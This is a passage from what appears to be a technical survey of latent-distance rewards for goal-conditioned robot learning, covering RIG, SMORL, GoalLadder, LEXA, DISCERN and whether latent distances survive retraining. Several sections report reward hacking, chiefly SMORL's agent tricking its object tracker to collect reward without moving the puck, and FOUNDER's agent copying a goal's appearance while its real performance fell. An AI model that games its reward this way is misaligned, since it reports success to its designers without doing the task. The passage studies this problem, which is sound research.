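The test on a physical arm gives clearer evidence. After about 25,000 steps of practice, the researchers ran 15 trials and measured by hand how far the puck finished from its target. The mean error was 4.5 cm for RIG (standard deviation 2.5) and 14.9 cm for HER (standard deviation 5.4). So the final policy moved the puck to roughly the right place, and a better latent reward had led to a better real outcome. The team could not track the puck during practice, so the learning curve for this task shows only the latent reward. The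 curve rises steadily, but it doesn't show whether the puck's error fell at the same time or whether the arm improved first.

### What a reconstruction loss preserves

A reconstruction loss adds up errors over pixels, so an object affects the loss in proportion to its area and its contrast with the background. *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances* (2020) describes a reimplementation of RIG whose loss is the mean squared pixel error plus 0.001 times the KL term, which makes the trade-off between the two terms easy to calculate.

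An image autoencoder can get a lower loss by leaving a small object out of its embedding. For example, a puck might cover 16 pixels of a 64 by 64 greyscale image (4,096 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1) and differ from the table by 0.5. If the decoder outputs bare table where the puck should be, the loss rises by 16 × 0.25 / 4,096, or about 0.001. To avoid this, the embedding has to record the puck's two coordinates. Recording each one with σ = 0.1 adds about 2.3 to the KL term on average. With a KL weight of 0.001, recording both adds 4.6 × 0.001, or about 0.005, to the loss, which is more than leaving the puck out adds. Omitting an arm that covers 600 pixels at the same contrast would add about 0.037, so the embedding keeps the arm.

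A puck of 80 pixels would be about large enough to be worth encoding, which may be why RIG could push pucks at all. *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations* (2023) notes that drastically different states may differ by only a few pixels. Its method trains the autoencoder together with a simple model of how embeddings change from step to step, which encourages the encoder to keep things that move predictably.

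An embedding can also encode an object without the object having much influence on the distance. In *ROLL*, Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) tested this by plotting latent distance against the real distance between an object and its target in five simulated tasks. With an autoencoder trained on whole images, the two were only loosely related. The researchers then trained a second autoencoder on images with everything except the object removed. Its distances followed the real ones much more closely in all five tasks.

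The comparison agent used Skew-Fit, a successor to RIG that practises more on rare images. In a puck-pushing task with obstacles, it moved the arm to its position in the goal photograph and often ignored the puck, whereas the agent rewarded on object-only images moved the puck and ignored the arm. The object-only agent also ended with a smaller error on every task except door opening, where the two agents' errors were about equal.

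To erase the arm, Wang and colleagues recorded 2,000 images of it moving over an empty table and trained a network to recognize its pixels. The method requires a static background, and the designer has to decide in advance that the arm's position doesn't matter. When the arm covers the puck, the object-only image is nearly blank, so the researchers added a recurrent network that infers the puck's position from earlier frames. In a test that deleted 85% of the object's pixels, this network located the puck with an average error of about 1 cm, compared with 3.1 cm for the autoencoder alone. The reward then depends on a short history of images, which is a small step towards the belief-based rewards that Everitt and colleagues analysed.

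*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) reports a task on which an autoencoder reward failed. A simulated robot had three pushes to bend a rope into the shape shown in a goal image. An agent with a reward like RIG's didn't learn to do this with reasonable accuracy, while an agent rewarded on the rope's true position did. The researchers attribute this to the agent exploiting states that score well without achieving the goal. They didn't measure the latent reward in those states, and they ran each method only twice, so the autoencoder may instead have given too weak a signal to learn from.

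They did show why such states would matter. In a simple reaching task, they corrupted the true reward at random. The agent still learned when a large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance dropped sharply as they rewarded more of its failures. An agent that misses some rewards can still find others, but one that is rewarded for a failure learns to repeat it.

### Several objects

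A scene with several objects puts more strain on a single vector, which has to hold every position at once and keep track of which belongs to which object. Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2020), in *Self-Supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-Centric Representations*, built an agent called SMORL to avoid this. Its encoder, SCALOR, splits the image into objects and gives each one a "what" vector for its appearance and a "where" vector for its position and size. The goal is a single object in a new place. To compute the reward, SMORL looks for the object k whose appearance is closest to the goal's:

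r = −‖whereₖ − where_g‖ if the appearances match closely enough, and a fixed value otherwise

The arm's position isn't part of the reward unless the encoder wrongly represents the arm as the object. Given a photograph with several objects, SMORL works on them one at a time and returns to any it later knocks out of place.

Zadaianchuk and colleagues compared SMORL with RIG and Skew-Fit, using five runs of each and measuring the pucks' average distance from their targets. SMORL did about as well as the better of the other two when the pucks started in fixed positions, and significantly better when they started in random positions. With two randomly placed pucks, RIG showed no progress after a million steps, while SMORL was still improving. RIG had earlier succeeded with two pucks on an easier task, in which each puck and its target stayed in their own half of the table.

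The reward was only part of RIG's difficulty. Zadaianchuk and colleagues also trained an ordinary agent on the pucks' true coordinates and rewarded it for moving all of them into place together. The agent handled two pucks but failed to rearrange any when there were three or four. SMORL, given the same coordinates, still made progress with four, so some of its advantage comes from moving the objects one at a time.

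In *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024) isolated the encoder's effect on the policy by giving an agent RIG-style embeddings as input but computing its reward from the cubes' true positions. The agent learned to push one cube but learned nothing with two or more. A perfect reward wasn't enough, because the policy still had to infer the positions from the same embedding.

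Their experiments also show a weakness in SMORL when the three target positions touch each other, because placing one cube can then disturb another. SMORL succeeded in 72% of these trials, even with true coordinates. An agent that Haramati and colleagues designed to take account of all the cubes together succeeded in 96% with true coordinates and 71% from images. These agents were trained on the true reward. When the researchers replaced it with a distance between the sets of objects detected in the two images, after filtering out the arm, performance fell. Separating the objects makes a latent reward more useful, but in these tests it remained worse than measuring the cubes directly.

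An early version of SMORL also produced one of the clearest cases of an agent exploiting its own perception. SCALOR gives each object an identity and tracks it from frame to frame, so Zadaianchuk and colleagues at first computed the reward from the position of whatever had the right identity. SCALOR assumes that two objects can't be in the same place, but in a flat camera image, an arm above a puck appears to be where the puck is. The agent learned to hold the arm directly over the puck until SCALOR assigned the puck's identity to the arm. It then got the reward by moving the arm to the target without the puck.

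This closely resembles the gripper that hides the block from the camera, but here the agent found the trick during ordinary training. Matching objects by appearance removed this loophole, since an arm doesn't look like a puck. The paper doesn't report how often the agent used the trick or how much reward it gained from it.

### GoalLadder

*GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) still uses distance in an autoencoder's latent space as a reward. A person describes the task in words, such as opening a drawer, and a vision-language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) helps to find a goal image. The model compares pairs of images from the agent's attempts and picks the one in each pair that is closer to the description. Because the model makes mistakes, GoalLadder keeps up to ten candidate images and rates them with the Elo system from chess, in which each comparison shifts the ratings only a little.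 Every 5,000 steps, the top-rated image becomes the goal.

GoalLadder then computes a reward much like RIG's, based on the Euclidean distance between the current and goal embeddings in a 16-dimensional autoencoder space. The autoencoder keeps learning, but the agent uses a frozen copy that changes only when the goal is due for an update, and GoalLadder then recalculates all the stored rewards. It also rescales the rewards to between 0 and 1 and raises them to the 20th power. A rescaled reward of 0.9 becomes 0.12 and one of 0.99 becomes 0.82, so the agent gets a large reward only when it is very close to the goal image. This discourages it from settling for a partial match, but doesn't help if the autoencoder gives success and failure nearly the same embedding.

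Zakharov and Whiteson tested GoalLadder on two classic control problems and five simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each. It averaged about 95% success, compared with about 45% for the next best method that used a vision-language model. GoalLadder nearly matched an agent trained on the environments' own rewards. It beat that agent at opening a drawer, because the agent sometimes reached the handle without learning to pull it.

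These results show no gap between reward and success, but the experiments weren't designed to detect one. The paper doesn't plot latent distance against task progress, and it acknowledges that visual similarity may be a poor measure of progress in some settings. The problem also wouldn't show up in several of the tasks. For example, when the goal image shows the gripper holding a button down, the gripper can't reach that position without pressing the button, so an agent that matched only the arm would still succeed.

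Sweeping a cube into a hole is a harder test, because the arm can finish in the right place with the cube still on the table. GoalLadder averaged 95% over seven tasks, so it must have succeeded at this one at least 65% of the time. Its reward must therefore have guided both the arm and the cube in most runs.

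## Retrained autoencoders: why the data do not fix latent distances

RIG's reward takes its weights from the autoencoder, so retraining it could change which behaviour is rewarded. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) trained the same model from scratch more than once on the same measurements of gene activity in cells. Each run grouped the cells into similar clusters, but the clusters' positions relative to each other differed, and the Euclidean distances between cell types changed significantly. Retraining could therefore change which two cell types appear most alike. Where an agent's reward depends on which of two states is closer to the goal, retraining could change that as well.

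Collecting more data would not determine the latent distances in a flexible autoencoder. These distances are non-identifiable, which means that models can fit equally well, even with unlimited data, and still disagree about them.

### Warping the latent space

Write f for the decoder. How well a variational autoencoder fits depends on the probability it gives to each image x, averaged over vectors z drawn from the prior:

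p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

Let h be a one-to-one map that moves points in the latent space but preserves the prior, so that if many points follow the bell curve before the move, they follow the same bell curve after it. A second model can assign each image the vector h(z) instead of z and use a decoder that first undoes h and then applies f. This model has the same prior and generates the same images with the same probabilities, so no collection of images can be evidence for one model over the other.

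The simplest example is a rotation of the whole space, which *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) uses in a standard proof that the latent vectors are not unique. A rotation does not harm a latent-distance reward, because it preserves every distance. *Only Bayes should learn a manifold* (Hauberg, 2018) gives an example that does change distances. It rotates each point about the origin by an angle that depends on its radius, producing a swirl.

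With a two-dimensional Gaussian prior, the probability density depends only on the radius r. Suppose the map rotates each point by

θ(r) = 30° × (r² − 1)

Each thin ring around the origin rotates rigidly. Its probability stays the same and is still spread evenly, so the prior is unchanged. Points at radius 1 stay where they are, and points at radius 2 rotate by 90°.

Put the goal at (1, 0), state A at (2, 0), and state B at radius 1 and an angle of 70°. The goal and B don't move, but A does:

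| State | Original position | Distance to goal | Position after the warp | Distance to goal after the warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 1.00 | (0, 2) | 2.24 |
| B | (0.34, 0.94) | 1.15 | (0.34, 0.94) | 1.15 |

A is closer to the goal in the first latent space and B is closer in the second, even though the two models assign the same probability to every image.

### What changes in the reward

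Because the warp is one-to-one, a state matches the goal exactly after the warp exactly when it did before. The reward −‖z − g‖ therefore has its maximum at the same state in both spaces. An agent that could always reach the goal exactly, and was rewarded only for its final state, would finish in the same state with either model.

The two models give partial credit differently. If the agent can't reach the goal and must settle for A or B, it ends up in A with the first model and in B with the second. Suppose that in A the gripper is in place but the block is not, while in B the block is in place but the gripper is not. Whether the agent moves the block then depends on which of two equally good models training happened to produce. Even when the goal is within reach, an agent rewarded at every step may take a different route or get stuck in a different place depending on the model.

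The warp also changes which states count as successes. With a threshold of 1.1, A succeeds in the first space, but neither state does in the second. A very small threshold reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Around A's position, the warp stretches small gaps by a factor of about 4.4 in some directions and shrinks them by the same factor in others, so a fixed threshold accepts a different set of states. Since camera noise makes a perfect match unlikely on a real robot, practical rewards always depend to some extent on distances that the warp can change.

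*Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) defines a computation on latent vectors as identifiable if it gives the same result for every model that fits the data equally well. By this definition, checking whether two images have the same embedding is identifiable, but ranking A and B by Euclidean distance is not.

A particular autoencoder can still give useful rewards. RIG's robot, for example, moved its puck to within a few centimetres of the target. But the fit to the images can't explain why its distances were useful, because a warped model with the same fit might have given worse ones. Something else in the training must have favoured a usable space.

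### How much freedom training leaves

Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that, for one-to-one decoders, the maps that can change the latent space without changing the fit to the data are exactly those that are compatible with the prior and that the permitted decoders can undo. Restricting the prior or the decoders therefore leaves fewer such maps. If the decoder must be linear and the prior is a standard normal distribution, only rotations and reflections remain, so the data fix all latent distances. An ordinary autoencoder has no prior to preserve, so it allows any one-to-one warp of the latent space that its two networks can represent.

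Many neural networks are piecewise linear because they are built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. For such decoders, *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) shows that the latent space is determined up to an affine map, which can rotate, shift, stretch and shear. The only affine maps that preserve a standard bell curve are rotations and reflections, so in theory the distances are fixed. However, a large enough ReLU network can approximate the swirl to any accuracy. The warped model then fits almost as well as the original, and a finite set of images may not be enough to tell them apart.

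The encoder restricts the choice further. Hauberg describes the warped autoencoder as equally optimal, which is true if the encoder can output a distribution of any shape. RIG's encoder outputs one standard deviation per coordinate, so its bell curves are always aligned with the axes. Kumar and Poole (2020) prove in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* that if the encoder can't represent the warped distributions, a warp can worsen the training loss without changing the fit.

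The example shows the size of this effect. Suppose the ideal bell curve for A's image is small and round. Because the angle of rotation grows with radius, the swirl shears this circle into a slanted ellipse about 20 times as long as it is wide. An axis-aligned bell curve fits the ellipse badly. With β = 1, even the best one raises the loss for that image by about

½ ln(1 + k²) ≈ 1.5

where k ≈ 4.2 is the strength of the shear at radius 2. The training therefore does prefer the original space to the warped one. A gentler warp would cost less, and it could still reverse the order of two states at nearly equal distances from the goal.

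Kumar and Poole tested the effect on small autoencoders trained on 4,000 artificial data points. With axis-aligned bell curves, runs that reached a lower loss agreed more closely on the latent space, apart from swapped or reflected axes. But they acknowledge that larger models of this type reach different solutions from different random seeds. One possible reason is that training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, where the uniqueness result applies.

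Separate runs often produce more similar spaces than the warp argument alone suggests. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits with several seeds and found that the resulting spaces had much the same internal arrangement. *Comparing the latent space of generative models* (2022) found that a simple linear map often carries one model's latent space to another's while preserving most of the information, even between different kinds of models.

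But a linear map can change a ranking. Stretching the first axis of the original example by a factor of 1.5 puts A at a distance of 1.50 from the goal and B at 1.36. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023) compared two image autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, and used 1,000 shared images to fit maps between their latent spaces. Rotations and reflections alone gave satisfactory translations, but the results suggest that the two spaces also differed in ways that no rotation could correct. Retraining may therefore preserve most comparisons between distant and nearby states but change those between states at similar distances from the goal.

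### Models that learn from successive frames

World models have a similar freedom. If a linear map changes the embedding, the predictor can adjust to compensate and forecast just as accurately. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves that two equally exact models can differ on which of two goals is closer to a given state, unless the state and both goals lie on one line. The paper adds that this doesn't necessarily make latent distance a poor planning objective, but that its agreement with the number of steps to the goal must come from something besides prediction.

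Some training methods exclude most warps by using the order of the frames. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) analyses LeJEPA, which pulls the embeddings of related images together while keeping the overall distribution of embeddings close to a standard bell curve. The swirl preserves the bell curve but conflicts with keeping related images close together. For example, two successive frames at (2, 0) and (2.1, 0) are 0.1 apart before the swirl and 0.45 apart after it, because the outer one turns 12° further.

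Their theorem covers a world whose hidden variables are independent, follow a bell curve, and drift randomly from frame to frame. If a variable has correlation ρ with its value in the next frame, a quadratic distortion of it has correlation ρ² and a cubic one ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, the three correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Pulling successive frames together in the latent space means maximizing this correlation, so the best encoder can rotate or reflect the variables but not distort them. They also prove that a planner whose objective doesn't change under rotation chooses the same actions in the latent space as it would with the true variables.

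These assumptions are hard to meet. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they sampled the joint angles from a bell curve, a linear map from the embedding accounted for 95% of the variation in the angles. When they used recordings of an agent controlling the arm, the overall linear match between angles and embeddings never exceeded 50%. Robot recordings usually resemble the second case, because the robot is performing a task and its joints have limits.

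*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to models that take actions as input, for worlds with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. The data must contain varied actions in the same state, and even the least predictable hidden variable must be predictable enough. If the current state and action determine 90% of the variance in the next frame's most predictable variable, they must determine more than 81% of the variance in the least predictable one. In the paper's experiments, the error changed smoothly across this boundary, so a model that just misses it may still do fairly well.

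Even where these theorems apply, the distances are in standard deviations of each variable in the training data. If the gripper typically moved 20 cm and the block 2 cm, a 2 cm error in the block's position would count as much as a 20 cm error in the gripper's. The embedding may also have many more coordinates than the world has variables. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) points out that, in that case, a bell-curve distribution doesn't determine which part of the embedding contains the true state, and whatever occupies the other coordinates also affects the distance.

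### Measuring distance through the decoder

Another approach is to accept that the coordinates are arbitrary and measure something that no warp can change. Draw a curve γ(t) in the latent space from the current embedding to the goal embedding. The decoder turns each point on it into an image, so the curve becomes a gradual sequence of images. Its length is the total amount by which the image changes along the way:

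length(γ) = ∫₀¹ ‖d/dt f(γ(t))‖ dt

The distance between the two embeddings is the length of the shortest such curve. A program can estimate this distance by placing points along a curve, decoding each one, and adding up the pixel differences between neighbouring images. The program then adjusts the curve until the total stops falling.

In the example, a straight line from A to the goal becomes a spiral in the warped space. The new decoder undoes the warp before decoding, so the spiral produces the same images as the line and has the same length when measured by how much those images change. This holds for every curve, including the shortest one.

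Syrota and colleagues prove that if two models give the same probabilities to the data, the decoded distance between any two images is the same in both. The theorem requires that both decoders are smooth and one-to-one, that they can produce the same set of images, and that every small movement in the latent space changes the image. It also has a technical condition that the latent space is bounded. The decoder of an ordinary variational autoencoder may not be one-to-one.

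The decoded images form a curved surface in the space of all images. Straight-line distance in latent space matches distance along this surface only if the surface is flat, meaning that it could be unrolled without stretching. A designer who wants the easily computed Euclidean distance to match distance along the surface must therefore restrict the decoder to flat surfaces.

To test the theorem, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models with different seeds on handwritten digits and another 30 on photographs of faces. They measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of images in every model and, for each pair, divided the standard deviation across models by the mean. Decoded distances varied clearly less than Euclidean ones on both datasets, although the face model wasn't guaranteed to be one-to-one. They still varied somewhat, as expected from models that fit the data only approximately.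 The experiment tested only the stability of distances, and no agent used them as a reward.

The encoder's own uncertainty provides a rough local version of the decoded distance. Let J be the matrix of the decoder's derivatives, which gives the change in each pixel for a small change in each latent coordinate. When the pixel noise has variance 1, Kumar and Poole's approximation for the best covariance of the encoder's bell curve is

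Σ = (I + JᵀJ/β)⁻¹

The bell curve is narrow in directions where the image changes quickly, so dividing a small latent gap by the encoder's standard deviation gives more weight to gaps that change the image more. *Quantitative Understanding of VAE as a Non-linearly Scaled Isometric Embedding* (2020) similarly concludes that the latent space reproduces distances between inputs once rescaled by the encoder's parameters. Over short distances, then, the Mahalanobis reward that Nair and colleagues first derived was closer to a decoded distance than the Euclidean one they adopted. It was less accurate over long distances because it applied the uncertainty at the current image to the whole gap.

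Decoded distances can be too short where data are missing. Hauberg shows that a model fitted to smooth data may produce nearly constant output far from its training examples. Moving through such a region barely changes the image, so the shortest curve runs through it. Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg (2024), in *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries*, address this by training several decoders with one encoder. The decoders tend to disagree where there are few data. The method decodes neighbouring points on a curve with different decoders, so disagreement makes the curve longer. In tests with 30 seeds, the resulting distances were more stable than those of the most popular earlier method.

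Many world models have no decoder. For these, *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* links each training embedding to its nearest neighbours and measures the distance from the current state to the goal by adding up the lengths of the short links between them. A warp can still change those lengths, so the theorem doesn't cover this method, but the method avoids relying on straight-line distance across the whole space. On a simulated two-joint arm, it raised planning success for the most distant goals tested from 81% to 100% without retraining the model.

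### A geometry of appearances

Decoded distance improves on pixel subtraction because the curve includes the intermediate images. A block 20 cm away therefore counts as further than one 10 cm away. But each object's contribution still depends on how it looks. For a small sideways movement, the image changes in proportion to the object's contrast and the square root of the length of its edges. If the arm has nine times as much edge as the block and the same contrast, moving the arm 1 cm counts three times as much as moving the block 1 cm. The agent may again prefer to put the arm in place and leave the block, and this preference will now be the same under every retrained model.

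The distance is also the same in both directions, even though many tasks are harder in one direction than the other. A robot can push a cup off a table in a second but may be unable to put it back. The path down and its reverse pass through the same images, so they have the same decoded length. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues more generally that a planner needs to group states by what it can do from them, and that states that look alike may differ greatly in this respect. Temporal distance is meant to capture this directly by counting steps instead of changes in the image.

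Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that their distances depend on how the designer chooses to compare images. They argue that most data come with units of measurement, which make the choice easier. But a robot's camera measures pixel brightness, while the designer cares about how many centimetres separate the block from its mark. Counting only the block's pixels, as Wang and colleagues in effect did by erasing the arm, would make differences in brightness correspond more closely to that distance.

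## LEXA: agents that match the robot arm and ignore the object

A robot's arm usually fills more of the image than the block it has to move, and it is the part of the scene the robot can move most easily. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) examines how this affects an agent with a latent reward. The agent, LEXA (Latent Explorer Achiever), can train on either the cosine similarity between latent vectors or an estimate of how many steps remain to the goal.

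### Two policies inside a world model

LEXA first practises for a long time without anyone giving it a task. It learns a world model from camera images. At every step, the model combines its previous state, the last action and the embedding of the new image into an updated state, which therefore carries some memory of earlier frames. The model can also predict later states without new images, and LEXA trains two policies on these imagined sequences.

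The explorer looks for unfamiliar situations. LEXA trains several small networks, each starting from different random weights, to predict the next model state. Their predictions differ more where data are scarce, so the explorer's reward is the variance between them. Because the explorer plans in imagination, it can aim for a situation several steps beyond anything the robot has seen, while RIG's imagined goals stay close to past observations.

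The achiever learns to reach goals. LEXA picks a stored image at random, embeds it, and rewards the achiever for getting close to it in rollouts simulated by the world model. The robot also practises reaching such goals in the actual environment, which helps correct errors in the world model. After training, a person supplies a goal image and the achiever tries to reach it without further learning.

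### How the arm outweighs the block

For the cosine reward, LEXA infers a model state from the goal image and compares it with the current state. Once both vectors have length 1, cosine similarity is squared distance in another form:

‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2·cos(s, g)

Suppose that at the start of an episode the arm accounts for 9 units of squared distance and the block for 1. Moving only the arm into place cuts the total by 90%, from 10 to 1, while moving only the block into place cuts it by 10%.

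A complete match still scores best, so an agent judged only on its final state would have a reason to move the block too. But the achiever collects a reward at every step. In a 150-step episode where the arm can reach its final pose in 5 steps, going straight there gives a total penalty of 5 × 10 + 145 × 1 = 195. If the arm instead spends 50 steps moving the block and returning, at a penalty of about 10 per step, the total is 500, even though the penalty is zero from then on. Ignoring discounting, the block is worth moving only if moving it and returning takes fewer than 20 steps.

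Mendonca and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity depends too much on the robot's position and produces poor policies that ignore objects. Large pretrained encoders have a related problem. *DOCK* (2026) tested planners on 21 tasks using images with the robot arm removed. Planners that minimized the distance between frozen features solved at most 9 tasks and left the object 30 cm or more from its goal on average, while a planner using a learned cost function centred on the object solved 15. Removing the arm wasn't enough, probably because most of the remaining image patches show background.

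### Temporal distance

Temporal distance instead counts the steps needed to reach the goal. In the example above, the robot needs about 50 steps to move the block and bring the arm back. Moving the arm to its final pose first reduces the latent distance by 90%, but the robot still needs about 50 steps because the arm has to leave again to fetch the block.

LEXA learns this quantity from its own imagined sequences. It picks two states k steps apart and trains a network d to predict the gap as a fraction of the sequence length H:

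d(eₜ, eₜ₊ₖ) ≈ k/H

With H = 15, for example, two states 6 steps apart have a target of 0.4. Here e is the image embedding that the world model predicts from its state. LEXA compares these embeddings rather than full states because a full state includes memory of earlier frames, which a single goal photograph can't supply. The achiever's reward is −d(eₜ, g).

Every such pair comes from a single short sequence, so the network gets no examples of states that are far apart. It might output a small distance between an image with the block in the left bin and one with it in the right, which would reward the achiever for doing nothing. LEXA therefore adds negative examples, in which the second image comes from a different trajectory and the target is the maximum distance, 1. These made up a tenth of the training pairs. Without them, the agent learned more slowly on the block tasks.

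The label is crude because two trajectories may pass through nearly the same situation. It also assigns the same distance to goals 20 and 200 steps away, so the reward barely reflects progress until the achiever is within H steps of the goal.

### Where each reward did better

Mendonca and colleagues tested both rewards in four simulated environments. RoboBins has an arm, two bins and two blocks, and RoboKitchen has an arm that can move a kettle, flip a light switch and open cabinets. The other two each have a walking robot, one with two legs and one with four, that has to copy a body pose from a photograph.

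| Environment | Success with temporal distance | Success with cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| RoboKitchen | 37.5% | 6.0% |
| RoboBins | 69.4% | 45.8% |
| Four-legged poses | 31.4% | 56.1% |
| Two-legged poses | 36.7% | 73.1% |

The cosine agent did learn to move some objects. At the best point in training, it pushed the front block into place every time and also placed it correctly every time, compared with 89% for the temporal agent. It did worse than the temporal agent on the three tasks that required moving both blocks, succeeding in 50%, 0% and 0% of trials, compared with 94%, 44% and 33%. In the kitchen, the cosine agent opened each of two cabinets about half the time but never completed a task with two objects.

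How heavily the arm is weighted seems to matter most when there are many objects or the objects are hard to see. Mendonca and colleagues explain the wide gap in the kitchen the same way. The success rates fit this explanation but don't test it directly, because they don't measure how closely the arm matched its goal pose in the failed trials.

Cosine similarity did better on the pose tasks because those tasks required matching only the robot's body. The agent could also use cosine similarity immediately, but had to learn temporal distance from scratch.

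Matching a body's pose can still be the wrong objective when the task is to move. *FOUNDER* (2025) describes an agent that converts a target sequence, such as running, into a single goal state in its world model. When the agent trained on cosine similarity, its latent reward rose while its real performance started well but got worse. The paper calls this reward hacking and suggests that the agent copied the appearance of the goal without learning the movement. With a temporal-distance reward, latent reward and real performance generally rose together. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) still used LEXA's version of this reward.

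### DISCERN: making the goal recognizable

Three years before LEXA, Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, had changed the embedding instead of the distance. Their agent, DISCERN, receives a goal image and acts for a fixed number of steps. A second network then has to pick out the goal from a line-up that also contains K decoys, using only the agent's final image. It gives the true goal the probability

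P = exp(β·c_g) / (exp(β·c_g) + Σₖ exp(β·cₖ))

where c_g is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the final image and the goal, cₖ is the similarity to decoy k, and β = K + 1. With three decoys, similarities of 0.9 to the goal and 0.4 to each decoy give P ≈ 0.71. Training adjusts the embedding to raise P, and the agent's reward is c_g, or zero if c_g is negative.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine among fish that it can't directly control. The fish's positions in the final image give little information about which goal the agent received, so encoding them helps little in training. DISCERN learned to match the submarine's position and ignore the fish. It reached a large share of its goals, while agents rewarded on pixel distance or an autoencoder's embedding didn't reach theirs reliably.

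The same preference is a disadvantage when the task is to move a block. If every image in the line-up shows a different arm pose, matching the arm is enough to identify the goal, wherever the block is. Warde-Farley and colleagues saw something similar in simulated control tasks. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, DISCERN learned to match the cart's position but not the pole's angle. In a task where a finger can spin a free-turning part, it matched the finger and ignored the part. DISCERN and the alternatives all had at most negligible success on a task with a robotic manipulator.

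DISCERN's reward therefore favours whatever the agent controls most directly. Temporal distance gives more weight to what takes longest to change, which is usually the object in a manipulation task.

### Steps taken by whom?

The number of steps to a goal depends on the policy. LEXA's network learns to estimate this number from the achiever's own imagined behaviour, so early in training its estimates reflect how long a poor policy takes. Mendonca and colleagues expect the estimates to approach the shortest possible time as the policy improves. Until then, the reward would keep changing even if the encoder stayed fixed.

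*Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues, 2019) describes a side effect of this. Suppose an agent succeeds when it is within 5 steps of the goal. A policy that covers 1 cm per step has to get within 5 cm, but once it learns to cover 3 cm per step, it succeeds at 15 cm. The episode ends there, so the agent never practises the last stretch. In tests with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the region that counted as success grew during training. It grew much less when the distance was learned only from random steps the robot took after each episode. Both versions reached about the same share of goals by an independent measure, so the growth did little harm in these tests.

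A model trained on recordings has a similar problem, because the recorded robot may have taken an indirect route. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* handles this by penalizing overestimates of the time between two states more heavily than underestimates. If three recordings take 10, 20 and 30 steps between the same two states, ordinary averaging gives an estimate of 20. Weighting overestimates nine times as heavily gives about 12.7, closer to the fastest recorded route.

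*VLD* (2025) shows that learning distances from video can fail when the recordings have no clear destination. The paper trains a network on up to 3,000 hours of video to predict the number of steps from a robot's current view to a goal, which a person can specify with an image or a sentence. The exact number is often impossible to infer from one view, so the paper checks whether the predictions put views in the right order. It uses Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. On simulated indoor routes of up to 20 steps, the network scored 0.82 after training on simulated and real videos. After training only on real videos, it gave nearly the same answer everywhere and scored 0.10. The paper attributes this to people in walking videos turning, pausing and exploring, which makes the time between two frames a poor guide to the time needed to travel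 between them.

The researchers trained a navigation policy in simulation on the true distance with artificial errors added. When they replaced that distance with the network's predictions, only at test time, success fell from 91% to 73%. A policy that used the network's predictions throughout training reached 57% and took far more computation to train. The training reward was based on the true distance, so these results support using learned distance as an input to a policy but don't show that it is safe as a reward. The researchers haven't tested the system on a physical robot.

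### Distances with a direction

Temporal distance can also help a planner with a frozen world model. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) uses it in place of Euclidean distance in LeWorldModel, leaving the encoder and predictor unchanged. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that, in a two-room environment, a temporal cost is 24% higher for crossing the wall than for covering the same distance within a room. With this cost, the planner reaches 98% of distant goals, compared with 26% with latent distance.

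A wall slows movement in both directions, but some changes are easy to make and impossible to reverse. For example, a robot may be able to push a cup off a table but not put it back. A symmetric temporal distance, such as the average of the times there and back that Venkattaramanujam and colleagues used, can't represent this asymmetry.

Boock, Akgül and colleagues (2026), in *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies*, start from the expected hitting time, the average number of steps a policy takes to reach a goal for the first time. They prove that under certain conditions it has a simple form:

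V(x, g) = (φ(g) − φ(x)) · ω_g

Here φ(x) is the embedding of state x, and ω_g is a vector specific to the goal g. The trip from x to g uses ω_g and the return trip uses ωₓ, so the two trips can take different times.

This also addresses some of the ambiguity that makes Euclidean distances unreliable after retraining. Under further conditions, any two embeddings that give the correct hitting times differ only by an invertible linear map, which doesn't change the hitting times. For example, if retraining doubles one coordinate of φ, halving the same coordinate of ω_g gives the same V.

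The proof assumes that the average effect of each action on the embedding is linear, and that some policy can reach every goal. Boock and colleagues acknowledge that another condition still needs checking in nonlinear environments. Small one-step prediction errors can also grow into large errors in hitting time when the goal is hard to reach.

The algorithm they tested departs from the formula. It measures the length of the straight line between two embeddings and multiplies it by

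exp(β·(1 − cos ξ))

where ξ is the angle between the direction of travel and the goal's vector. With their setting of β = 0.1, this factor lies between 1 and about 1.22, so a trip in one direction can never cost more than 22% more than the reverse. The algorithm then searches for a route through a graph of stored states. On one of the largest mazes, adding the directional factor raised the average score from 65.2 to 73.8. Across six benchmarks, it helped in four and did slightly worse in two. But a one-way drop needs a much larger penalty than 22%, and the graph always contains a route back.

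### Being near the goal and being able to reach it

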